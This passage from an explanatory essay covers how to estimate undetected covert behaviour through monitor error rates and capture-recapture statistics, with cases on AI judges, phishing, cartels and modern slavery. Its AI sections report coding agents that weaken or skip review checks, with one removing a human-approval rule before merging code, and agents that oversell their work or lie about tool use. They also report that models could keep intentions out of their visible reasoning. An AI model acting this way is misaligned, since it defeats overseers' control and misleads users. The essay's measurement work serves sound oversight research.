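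Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged sessions and find 100 real cases, which implies about 1,000 among all 2,000. They also check 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged sessions and find three real cases, which implies about 294 more. The estimated total, N, is then 1,294. The estimated detection rate, d, is 1,000/1,294, or 77%, and the estimated false positive rate, f, is 1,000/98,706, or 1.0%.

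The estimate depends heavily on those three cases. Allowing for chance, the number of missed cases among the unflagged sessions could be from about 60 to 860, and d could be from 0.54 to 0.94. Reviewers can narrow these ranges by checking more of the sessions that came close to triggering the monitor, where missed cases are more likely, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

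Once researchers have measured d and f, they can apply them to later data without labelling everything again. The labelled set doesn't need to contain real and innocent cases in the same proportions as the population, because d comes only from the real cases and f only from the innocent ones. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the mix in its labelled set, the corrected estimate stayed almost unbiased. But the labelled cases must be as easy to judge as the cases in the population. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Among its labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. Every pair involved an AI reviewer, and the study calls it plausible but untested that the error rates are the same when both reviewers are human.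 The assumption is riskier still when adversaries adapt, however carefully the older cases were labelled.

Few organisations read all their unflagged cases, but *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an example. An AI agent took food and drink orders, an AI judge graded its conversations, and an automatic gate was meant to stop faulty versions. Human reviewers read the full transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two, so d was about 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a larger batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged nothing. The correction cannot be used for this batch, because d and f are both zero and it becomes zero divided by zero.

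The AI judge had detected many of the defects. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use those notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The relevant d is therefore the one for the whole system, including what happens after the detector finds something. Testing the judge alone would have given a much higher figure.

### Using a period known to be clean

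If investigators know of a time when the behaviour hardly existed, they can measure f without labelling anything, because almost every flag from that time is a false alarm. Visokay, Pan and colleagues did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), with 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. They assumed that AI had written almost none of the pages collected before 2022.

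They had set their main detector to flag 1% of human writing in standard test collections. On the early web pages, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. To check that the early pages were human-written, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two.

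The difference between a false-positive rate f of 1% and one of 4.5% is large enough to make the estimate misleading. If the detector flags 10% of texts and d is about 0.725, roughly the value found for English text written entirely by AI, the estimated prevalence is 12.6% with f at 1% and 8.1% with f at 4.5%.

Visokay and colleagues couldn't estimate d from an old collection of web pages, so they used collections of text known to come from language models. They left out one collection that the detector's developers had used to train it, because including it would have raised d to 0.90 and lowered the estimated prevalence by about 20%. For text in other languages, d was only 0.36. After correcting for these differences, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. Their method also allowed f to change after 2021, in case human writing or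 web design had changed.

Investigators of covert behaviour rarely have a period they know to be free of it. An intelligence service can't name a year when it had no spies in its ranks. If it treated a quiet year as clean, it would count some of that year's spies as false alarms. Its estimate of the false-alarm rate f would then be too high, and its estimate of prevalence too low.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

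In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave once released. The researchers took real conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including false claims about using tools, fabricated facts and several types of forbidden content. After release, the same grader examined the new model's replies to real users. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Because the prompts came from real use, the models rarely had reason to recognise them as tests.

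Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate the grader later found. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the grader found 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

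The simulation predicted large changes well. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got it right in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, though, the simulation did no better on the study's main measure than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

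The forecasts and the later results are both shares of replies that the grader flagged. Williams and colleagues say so, and add that the graders have been validated but may be imperfect. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicts the grader's output, which is not quite the same as predicting misbehaviour. If the grader missed half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast could match the later results exactly and the true rate would still be twice the forecast.

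False alarms matter too at such low rates. A grader with an f of 0.035% would flag 35 of every 100,000 innocent replies, as many as it flagged for calculator hacking. Reviewers would have to label about 8,600 innocent replies to expect three false alarms at that rate.

A change in the flagged rate between models is easier to interpret than the rate itself, because subtracting one model's rate from another's cancels f if d and f are the same for both. The grader flagged 65 replies per 100,000 for lying about tools with GPT-5.2 and 207 with GPT-5.4, so the true rate must have risen by at least 142 per 100,000 if the grader was equally accurate on both. The simulation had predicted this rise, with a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

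OpenAI also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour outside its 20 categories. It found none in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, but the study did not measure how reliably it would do so. The main evidence for this assumption is that the same kind of search, applied afterwards to simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that leaves visible traces.

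Outsiders can't repeat the study on private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were typically within about a factor of three. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a task was finished. These categories are also the closest to concealment, and old chats contain little of the work in which they arise.

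### Coding agents that evade review

A study published in August 2026 looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own work. It counted "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, and "overselling", in which it gives the user a falsely favourable account of its work. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that required a human to approve its code, merged the code, then restored the rule.

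The researchers used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and took several steps to avoid false alarms in severe cases. They ran early versions of its instructions on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases it called severe, and revised the instructions where it had been wrong. The final instructions told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence, to excuse honest mistakes, and to resolve any doubt in the agent's favour. A second model then argued against each severe finding and could overturn it.

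Each of these steps lowers f, and most probably lower d as well. The second model reviewed only cases that the judge had called severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't recover misses. The study compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but reports no value for d. If the judge raised no false alarms and caught half of the severe cases, the true rate of monitor evasion would be 3.8%. If it caught only 22%, as the gate on the food-ordering agent did, the true rate would be 8.6%. But if the judge had d = 0.9 and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, the true rate would be only 1.0%.

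The researchers found it especially hard to catch agents that misled users by leaving things out, such as one that called its code ready without mentioning that it had skipped a required review. The judge had to check the whole session for something that wasn't there. The deceptions it missed are therefore likely to include a disproportionate number of omissions.

The 1.9% is also hard to apply elsewhere, because a company with different rules for reviewing code could see a very different rate. A single user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, perhaps because that user had set unusually detailed review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

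### Behaviour that the labellers cannot recognise

Hand-labelling measures d correctly only if the labellers can recognise real cases. Suppose a population contains 100 real cases, of which 60 are crude and 40 are subtle enough to fool human reviewers. The detector catches 48 of the crude cases and 2 of the subtle ones, so its true d is 0.5. Reviewers who label every case will count 60 real ones, of which the detector caught 48, and conclude that d is 0.8. They will also record the two subtle cases it caught as false alarms. Labelling more cases of the same kind would make the reviewers more confident in their estimate of prevalence, but it would still be 40% too low.

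Gallwitz and Kreil's inspection has this weakness because they looked for signs of automation in the timing of posts, the software that sent them and how accounts interacted with others. A bot that imitated a person well on all three would have passed as human. Their results are strong evidence that Botometer's flags were mostly false alarms, but much weaker evidence that no well-disguised bots existed.

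Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour in AI models often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. If a model learned to keep its intentions out of this reasoning, the grader and any human labellers who relied on the same text would miss more cases. The measured d could then stay high while the true d fell.

Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring d on text they already knew came from language models. Investigators of covert behaviour can do something similar by planting their own cases, provided that real cases are no harder to catch than the planted ones.

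## How can two overlapping lists of caught cases reveal those missing from both?

Many investigators have only a list of the cases they have caught, not a detector they can run on a whole population. If someone else has compiled a second list of the same kind, they can use each list to estimate the other's detection rate. Suppose a platform's list contains 60% of the covert accounts that outside researchers found on their own. The platform's list then probably contains about 60% of all covert accounts, where the total includes accounts that nobody has found.

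Capture-recapture estimates a total from how far two or more incomplete lists of caught cases overlap. Biologists using this method catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. According to the textbook chapter *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, John Graunt used the principle to estimate the population of London in 1662. The Danish biologist C.G.J. Petersen brought it to ecology in 1896, and Lincoln used it in 1930 to estimate the number of ducks. Statisticians name the basic formula after Petersen and Lincoln.

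### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

Suppose the platform has found 60 covert accounts (list A), the researchers have found 50 (list B), and 30 accounts are on both lists. List A contains 30 of the 50 accounts on list B, so its detection rate, d, is about 0.6. Dividing the 60 accounts on list A by 0.6 gives a total, N, of 100. In one step,

N = (accounts on A × accounts on B) / accounts on both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

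| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not on list A | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The lists contain 80 different accounts between them, so C is 80, which leaves 20 accounts hidden. The rows of the table give the same answer. List B contains half of the accounts on list A. If it also contains half of the accounts that A missed, then the 20 accounts found only on B are that half, and the other 20 are on neither list.

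The formula tends to overestimate the total when the lists are short, because it divides by the overlap. If chance lowered the overlap from 30 to 25, the estimate would rise by 20, but if chance raised it to 35, the estimate would fall by only 14. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

N = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 99.4

The correction hardly matters here, but it makes a large difference for short lists. For two lists of 10 cases with one in common, the original formula gives an estimate of 100 and Chapman's gives 59.5. If the lists have no case in common, the original formula divides by zero and Chapman's gives 120, though there is little evidence behind that number. According to the textbook chapter, the corrected estimate is nearly unbiased once the overlap reaches about seven.

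The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − both)(B − both) / [(both + 1)² × (both + 2)]

where A and B are the lengths of the lists. In the example it comes to about 61, so the standard deviation is about 7.8. Fewster, in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture*, recommends an interval that divides and multiplies the estimate by the same factor, because the errors are lopsided. Here the factor is 1.17, and the 95% interval runs from about 85 to 116 accounts. Since investigators already know of 80, the number of hidden accounts could be anything from 5 to 36.

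Estimates vary less when the two lists share more cases. The textbook chapter describes a simulated population of 1,000 animals, 400 of them marked. When the second catch was 50 animals, 487 of 500 estimates fell between 705 and 1,570, and when it was 400 animals, 478 of 500 fell between 910 and 1,105. Lists of spies or influence operations are usually short, so chance alone would leave a wide range of estimates.

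### Four conditions

The estimate is valid only under four conditions. The population must be closed, meaning that no case begins or ends between the making of the two lists. Analysts must match the records correctly, recognising when a case appears on both lists and not mistaking two cases for one. The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. A tip from the researchers to the platform would break this condition. Finally, on at least one of the lists, every case must have had the same chance of appearing.

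The estimate can be correct even if one list is badly biased, as long as the other catches every group at the same rate. In the earlier example of 100 operators, half skilled and half clumsy, suppose list A catches 60% of both groups, while list B catches 60% of the clumsy operators and 5% of the skilled ones. On average, list A will have 60 operators and list B 32.5, with 19.5 on both. The formula gives 60 × 32.5 / 19.5 = 100, the correct total. List B contains few skilled operators, but because A catches both groups equally well, the share of B's operators who are also on A still matches A's overall detection rate of 60%. If both lists mostly missed the skilled operators, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

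An analyst can't test whether two lists are independent using the lists alone. They provide three counts (cases on A only, on B only and on both), and all three are needed to estimate N and the two detection rates, so independence has to be assumed. The formula also requires every entry to be a real case. A false alarm on one list seldom has a match on the other, so it lowers the share in common and raises the estimate.

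### Three or more lists

A third list lets analysts measure some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. Suppose the government has its own list, G, and the researchers often pass their findings to the platform.

| | On list G | Not on list G |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 20 | 20 |
| On A only | 10 | 10 |
| On B only | 5 | 5 |
| On neither A nor B | 15 | unknown |

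We can see how A and B are related among the 50 accounts on the government's list because we know how many of those accounts were missed by both. If A and B were independent, 20 × 15 would roughly equal 10 × 5, but it is six times as large. The ratio of these two products, called the odds ratio, is 1 for independent lists and above 1 when cases on one list are more likely to be on the other.

If the ratio is also six among the accounts that are not on G, then 20 × hidden / (10 × 5) = 6, so there are 15 hidden accounts and 100 in total. Lists A and B alone, with 60 and 50 accounts and 40 in common, would have given a total of 75.

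Statisticians do this with log-linear models, which add up terms to predict the logarithm of the number of cases in each cell of the table. One term sets the overall size, and each list has a term for its length. An interaction term describes how much more or less often two lists catch the same cases than independent lists would. In this example, it is the logarithm of six. An analyst can include an interaction term for each pair of lists.

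The models still need an identifying assumption, which in the example was that A and B are related in the same way among the accounts on G as among those missing from it. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) states the general assumption that the interaction between all the lists at once is zero. With four lists, analysts can estimate interactions among any three but must assume there is none among all four.

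Analysts must also choose which interactions to include. A model with none would estimate only six or seven hidden accounts in the example, for a total of about 91. *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection* (2022) tested ways to choose interactions on simulated populations with three lists, and warns that the wrong model can produce implausible totals. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) also describe significant pitfalls in these models, which are popular with epidemiologists partly because they are easy to use.

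Researchers have nonetheless applied these methods to many hidden populations. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) uses several lists to estimate the "dark figure" of undetected victims, and mentions earlier work on war casualties and people who inject drugs. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies the approach to AI agents' actions that are missing from every log.

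### Repeat detections on a single list

An analyst with only one list can learn something from cases that appear on it more than once. Suppose a platform records every time its staff come across a covert account during a month. They find 50 accounts: 30 once, 15 twice and 5 more often. The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the number they never came across is

(accounts detected once)² / (2 × accounts detected twice) = 30² / (2 × 15) = 30

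so the total is about 80.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events happen. If staff detect every account at the same average rate, r, the chances of zero, one and two detections are e^(−r), r × e^(−r) and r² × e^(−r) / 2. Squaring the chance of one detection and dividing by twice the chance of two gives e^(−r), the chance of no detections.

If some accounts are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the number missed. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* proves this for average counts. The bound can be far below the true number. If there were another 100 hard-to-find accounts, each detected an average of 0.05 times a month, staff would miss about 95 of them, find about five once and almost never find one twice. The estimate of missed accounts would rise from 30 to 41, but the true number would be about 125.

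Astronomers found this formula first. *Chao's Lower Bound Estimator and the Size of the Pleiades* reports that Ambartsumyan and colleagues used it in 1970 to estimate that 473 flare stars (stars that brighten suddenly) had not yet been seen to flare. In *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, Chao and Colwell (2017) trace its use for animal populations to Chao's 1987 paper.

Stars can flare again after astronomers have seen them, but a platform usually deletes a covert account as soon as it confirms what the account is. If it always did so, no account would be detected twice. If it deleted only some, too many accounts would appear exactly once, and the supposed lower bound could exceed the true total. To use the method, a platform would have to keep recording detections for a while before deleting accounts.

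Researchers can also estimate d directly from repeat detections. They have used this method to estimate how many people cross the US border without permission, assuming that migrants whom border agents catch and send back keep trying until they succeed, with the same risk of being caught each time. Suppose agents make 1,000 apprehensions and catch the same person again after 300 of them. Then d is 0.3 per attempt, and about 2,300 people (1,000 × 0.7/0.3) got through. The National Academies reviewed this work, called the assumptions strong and noted that one of the main estimates had no measure of uncertainty.

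### Phishing sites

Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, used two lists to count phishing attacks, in which criminals imitate a bank or other organisation to steal passwords. They compared two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days, treating a site's appearance in a report as a capture.

Web addresses were a poor unit to count, because phishers take over other people's machines and alter their addresses to get past filters. Weaver and Collins therefore grouped the sites in two ways. They combined attacks with similar behaviour into "scams", and they counted blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that hosted at least one attack. They estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of the scams and 80% of the blocks. This implies that about three scams were missing from both reports for every two on record, but a firm that used the reports to block whole groups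 of addresses would have missed only about a fifth of the groups involved.

The most doubtful condition is equal catchability, the assumption that every scam is equally likely to be caught. Weaver and Collins warn that reports may favour certain kinds of phishing. If both reports favoured the same kinds, they would overlap too much, and the true share of scams captured would be below 40%. Grouping addresses by scam helps with matching, since one scam may use many addresses, but grouping errors could merge separate scams or split one into several.

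### Threat-intelligence vendors

Security companies sell "indicators" of attacks, such as internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading vendors, counting each vendor's listing of an indicator as a capture.

The vendors use different names for the same hacking groups, so the researchers used a table kept by a well-known security expert to match them. They found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track between 2013 and 2018. On average, both vendors listed only 2.8% of the internet addresses linked to a group, 4.0% of the domain names, and 2.5% of the file fingerprints. The largest overlap for any group was 21%.

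Bouwman and colleagues also compared all the indicators the two vendors had listed in the same topic areas over five months of 2018. The vendors had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13.0% of the first vendor's list and 1.3% of the second's. The researchers did not estimate a total from this overlap, but the Lincoln-Petersen formula would give about 26,000 indicators. The two vendors together had listed about 3,700 of these, or 14%.

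That total is probably too high. The vendors get much of their information from their own customers' networks. If their customers differ, an attack that one vendor is well placed to see may be nearly invisible to the other, so the lists would overlap less than independent ones. As in the phishing study, equal catchability is the condition least likely to hold, but in that study the resulting estimate was probably too low.

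The population was not closed either. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it an average of more than a month after the first, and attackers may abandon an address in that time. Bouwman and colleagues treated indicators as valid for 360 days to avoid understating the overlap.

Comparing the two lists directly requires none of these conditions. The second vendor's list lacked 87% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first vendor's list lacked almost 99% of the second's. Unless most of those entries were false alarms or out of date, a customer of either vendor was missing many valid indicators. The data can't be used to estimate how many hacking groups neither vendor tracked, because the researchers chose the 22 groups for being on both lists.

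### European cartels

In a cartel, firms secretly agree to fix prices or share out a market. Ormosi (2014), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, concluded that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of cartel firms. Ormosi's 2011 working paper sets out the method, using data on 110 cartel cases that the European Commission uncovered between 1984 and 2005. These cases involved 492 firms, 94 of which the Commission caught more than once.

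A firm counted as captured in any year when it was exposed, whether through a raid, a complaint or a confession in return for leniency. Each year served as a separate list. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1996, the model treats the firm as catchable in every year between and counts each of those years as a miss. Suppose the Commission caught 40 firms both before and after 1995, and also caught 6 of them in 1995. Its detection rate for 1995 would then be about 6/40, or 15%. The full model also uses firms that the Commission never caught again, allowing for the chance that they had left the population.

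The estimated rate was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. The headline conclusion is misleading because these are yearly rates. At 15% a year, a firm that stayed in a cartel for six years would have a 62% chance of exposure. The estimates are close to those of older studies based on how long detected cartels had lasted. One such study, of American cartels between 1961 and 1988, estimated the yearly chance of detection at no more than 13% to 17%.

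The most doubtful condition is again equal catchability, because the model uses data only on firms the Commission has already caught. It therefore gives a detection rate but no total number of cartels. Ormosi argues that firms never caught must be at least as hard to catch as those that were, which would make the estimates an upper limit.

That is plausible for firms that are good at secrecy, but two things could have the opposite effect. A firm may hide better after it is first caught, making it harder to detect than a newcomer. The model also counts years when a repeat offender had stopped colluding as misses, unless evidence of its earlier collusion could still be found. Ormosi outlines a model that separates those years, but it would need much more data.

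After a first capture, only 29% of firms remained catchable into the following year (95% interval 19% to 41%), compared with 88% in later years. The other 71% may have given up collusion, gone out of business or learned to avoid detection, and the model can't distinguish between these.

### What an estimate for influence operations would require

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of hidden influence operations, though some studies come close. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) compared the accounts its method flagged with those in campaigns that Twitter had released. This comparison gives the overlap between two lists, but the study used it to evaluate the method. It assumed that Twitter had found every campaign and every account on the topics studied, so it counted any other flagged accounts as errors. The study acknowledges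 that some of these may have been real cases that Twitter missed. Someone would have to check them before using the method's results as a second list.

*Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) proposes using the two-list formula to estimate how many people a false story reached. Two methods of tracing the story would each produce a list of recipients. The study warns that the methods may not be independent because social media data is so interconnected.

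Platforms, outside researchers and governments could make an estimate possible by keeping compatible records.

| Condition | What each organisation would have to record |
|---|---|
| Closed population | When each operation started, when investigators found it and when anyone removed it |
| Correct matching | Account names, web domains and other identifiers, kept after removal, with a shared rule for what counts as one operation |
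| Independent lists | How investigators found each operation, including any tip from another organisation |
| Equal catchability | The country, language, platform and methods involved, so that analysts can estimate each type separately |

Records of tips between the two organisations could change the estimate considerably. Suppose a platform lists 40 operations and a government lists 15, with 10 in common. The formula gives a total of 40 × 15 / 10, or 60. If the government knew of 5 of those 10 only because the platform had told it, then it found 10 operations on its own, 5 of which are also on the platform's list. The estimate becomes 40 × 10 / 5, or 80. This correction is imperfect, because the government might have found some of the five tipped operations later without help.

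A government could keep its list secret and still contribute by giving it to a trusted third party, who would match it with the others and publish only the number of operations in each combination of lists. Removals are a bigger problem. Once a platform deletes an operation, researchers can no longer find it, so the platform's and researchers' lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

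Both teams could avoid this by searching a stored copy of the same month's data and sharing no leads until both had finished. The platform could still delete live accounts while they worked. It would have to give researchers access to much more data than they usually get, but even a few such months would be a better basis for an estimate than years of published takedowns.

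## When do overlapping lists give the wrong total?

The two-list formula gives the right total only if the lists are independent. If they aren't, the size of the error depends on the odds ratio between them, which is 1 for independent lists:

odds ratio = (cases on both × cases on neither) / (cases on A only × cases on B only)

Take the platform and the outside researchers again, with 30 covert accounts on both lists, 30 on the platform's list only and 20 on the researchers' list only. Rearranging the formula gives

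hidden accounts = odds ratio × 30 × 20 / 30 = odds ratio × 20

| Odds ratio | Hidden accounts | Total N | Platform's detection rate for accounts the researchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 75% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 23% |
| 10 | 200 | 280 | 13% |

In every row, the platform found 60% of the accounts on the researchers' list. The rows differ only in the share it found of the accounts the researchers missed, which nobody can calculate from the two lists. Assuming the lists are independent gives 20 hidden accounts, while assuming an odds ratio of 5 gives 100, and both estimates fit the 80 known accounts perfectly.

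Differences in skill alone can produce an odds ratio of almost 5, even if the two organisations have no contact. In the earlier population of 100 operators, half skilled and half clumsy, suppose each list independently catches 60% of the clumsy operators and 5% of the skilled ones. Each list then has 32.5 operators on average, about 18 of them on both, and the formula gives a total of 58 instead of 100. The odds ratio across the whole population is 4.7, because an operator on one list is probably clumsy and so is likely to be on the other list too.

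### Why lists overlap too much or too little

Tips make lists overlap more because they copy cases from one list to the other. Shared tools have the same effect, even if the organisations never speak, because a platform and researchers who use the same detection software will tend to find the same accounts and miss the same ones. Publicity can also increase the overlap. Once a newspaper exposes a campaign, both groups are likely to search for its accounts, while campaigns that no journalist has noticed are more likely to stay off both lists. In all these cases the overlap is too large, which makes the estimate too low.

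When two organisations divide the work between them, the estimate comes out too high instead. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, half foreign and half domestic. An intelligence agency catches 60% of the foreign ones and 10% of the domestic ones, and the police do the reverse. Each catches 35 campaigns, but on average only 6 are caught by both. The formula gives 35 × 35 / 6, or about 204, which is about twice the true total.

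The same set of lists can have both problems. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a Q&A from a group that analyses human-rights data, considers lists of victims compiled by opposing organisations. People who report an abuse to a charity may also talk to a church but avoid the state. The charity's list would then overlap too much with the church's and too little with the state's.

### Cases that no list could have caught

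Suppose another 1,000 covert accounts operate in private groups that neither the platform nor the researchers can search. The lists still have 60 and 50 accounts, with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100, as it would be with a million such accounts. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) show in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that, in general, adding any number of uncatchable cases to a population leaves the expected pattern among the caught cases unchanged. More lists would help only if at least one could include accounts from the private groups.

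Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, notes that analysts usually dismiss this difficulty by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. A biologist can often accept that restriction, but it is much harder for a counter-intelligence service to do so, because the spies it has no chance of catching may be the ones doing the most damage.

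### Two populations that produce the same data

Overlapping lists can give the wrong total even when every case has some chance of being caught. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same data if some cases are easier to catch than others.

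Link gives an example in a reply printed with the article by Holzmann and colleagues. Investigators search a population four times, and each case has a fixed chance of being caught in each search. In one possible population, three quarters of the cases have a 25% chance and the rest have a 75% chance. In the other, the chances vary smoothly between 0 and 1, with many cases near 0 and an average of 25% (a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2). If investigators have caught 650 different cases, the two populations compare as follows.

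| | Two groups | Smooth variation |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 280 | 280 |
| Caught twice | 180 | 180 |
| Caught three times | 120 | 120 |
| Caught four times | 70 | 70 |
| Never caught | 203 | 630 |
| Total N | 853 | 1,280 |

If p is a case's chance of being caught in one search, the expected numbers caught once, twice, three times and four times depend only on N times the average of p, N times the average of p², and so on up to p⁴. The second population is one and a half times as large as the first, but each of its averages is two thirds as large, so the products are equal and the expected counts match. A larger sample would measure the proportions more precisely but wouldn't help anyone choose between the populations. Chao's lower bound, adjusted for four searches, still gives a minimum of 163 hidden cases, which is below the true number in both populations.

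The problem can arise even without the many nearly uncatchable cases in the second population. In one example in Link's 2004 paper, every case has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six searches, yet two different distributions of catchability produce identical data. For every 100 caught cases, one distribution implies 15 hidden cases and the other implies 22. In another example, two commonly used types of smooth curve imply 83 and 156 hidden cases per 100 caught. Their predicted data differ so little that telling them apart would require an enormous sample.

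Holzmann and colleagues replied that an analyst can estimate the total if they know what type of distribution the chances of being caught follow. Three searches are enough for a beta distribution, for example. Link accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the data give no basis for choosing the type. For either population in the table, an analyst who knew the type could estimate the total. Link's objection is decisive for covert behaviour because nobody knows how skill is distributed among spies. Link advised recording whatever makes some cases easier to catch and allowing for it in the analysis. An analyst can do this for an operation's language or platform, but not for skills that investigators have never seen.

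Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that analysts could avoid the problem by using the complete likelihood, which also accounts for the number of distinct cases caught. But analysts would have to estimate both N and the share of cases missed from that single number. Taken by itself, it always fits best with no hidden cases, whatever the truth, so analysts can't use it to determine how many there are.

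### The assumption behind every total

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) extends Link's conclusion to every estimate from overlapping lists. An analyst can learn from the lists what proportion of the caught cases is on each combination of lists. To get a total, the analyst also needs a rule, called the identifying assumption, for converting those proportions into the share of cases on no list. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that a single equation linking the hidden cases to the visible ones can be enough. Two models with different rules can fit the lists equally well and give totals that are arbitrarily far apart.

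Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues illustrate this with civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four organisations recorded 4,400 deaths between them. If the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent, the two-list formula can be applied to them alone. They contain 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, which gives a total of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691. The original analysis of the same data instead assumed no four-way interaction among the lists, which gives 16,941.

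The two-list assumption is easier to defend than the four-list one because people can debate it using facts about how the lists were made. The interviewers worked in similar areas and made no special effort to include or avoid witnesses who had spoken to the other organisation. But Human Rights Watch chose some areas because of reports of abuses, which could have made the lists overlap too much. The four-list assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is plausible. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that an analyst who can't justify any identifying assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

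### The UK estimate of modern slavery

People have argued about these assumptions for almost two centuries. According to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, by Olivier Binette and Rebecca Steorts, Quetelet favoured a similar method for counting populations but gave it up when de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. The most thorough recent dispute concerns victims of modern slavery in the UK. Their exploiters keep them hidden, and some victims also have their own reasons to avoid the authorities.

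In 2014, the British government estimated that there had been between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery the previous year. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser at the Home Office (the interior ministry), explains the method in *Modern Slavery* (2014). He sorted the 2,744 people known to the National Crime Agency into five lists according to who had reported them: local authorities, charities and similar organisations, the police, other government bodies, or the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list, so the estimate depends heavily on how those 221 were spread across the lists.

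The lists were clearly not independent. People known to local authorities were more likely to also be known to charities and the police, perhaps because the authorities referred them. People known to charities were less likely to be known to government bodies, perhaps because some charities didn't want to share information with the state. Silverman allowed for this with a log-linear model, adding interactions between pairs of lists one at a time as long as each improved the fit enough. The final model had six of the ten possible interactions and gave a total of 11,313, with a 95% interval of about 9,900 to 13,000. Silverman called the findings tentative because the assumptions couldn't easily be verified. By 2018, the Home Office was calling the result the most robust estimate to date.

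Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that the interval was far too narrow. Silverman had used the data to choose the interactions, then calculated the interval as if that choice were certain. Including all ten interactions hardly changed the estimate, at 11,233, but widened the interval to 6,155–20,761. Whitehead and colleagues then simulated 10,000 sets of lists from a population with 8,432 hidden victims. Silverman's method gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time, compared with 94% when all ten interactions were included.

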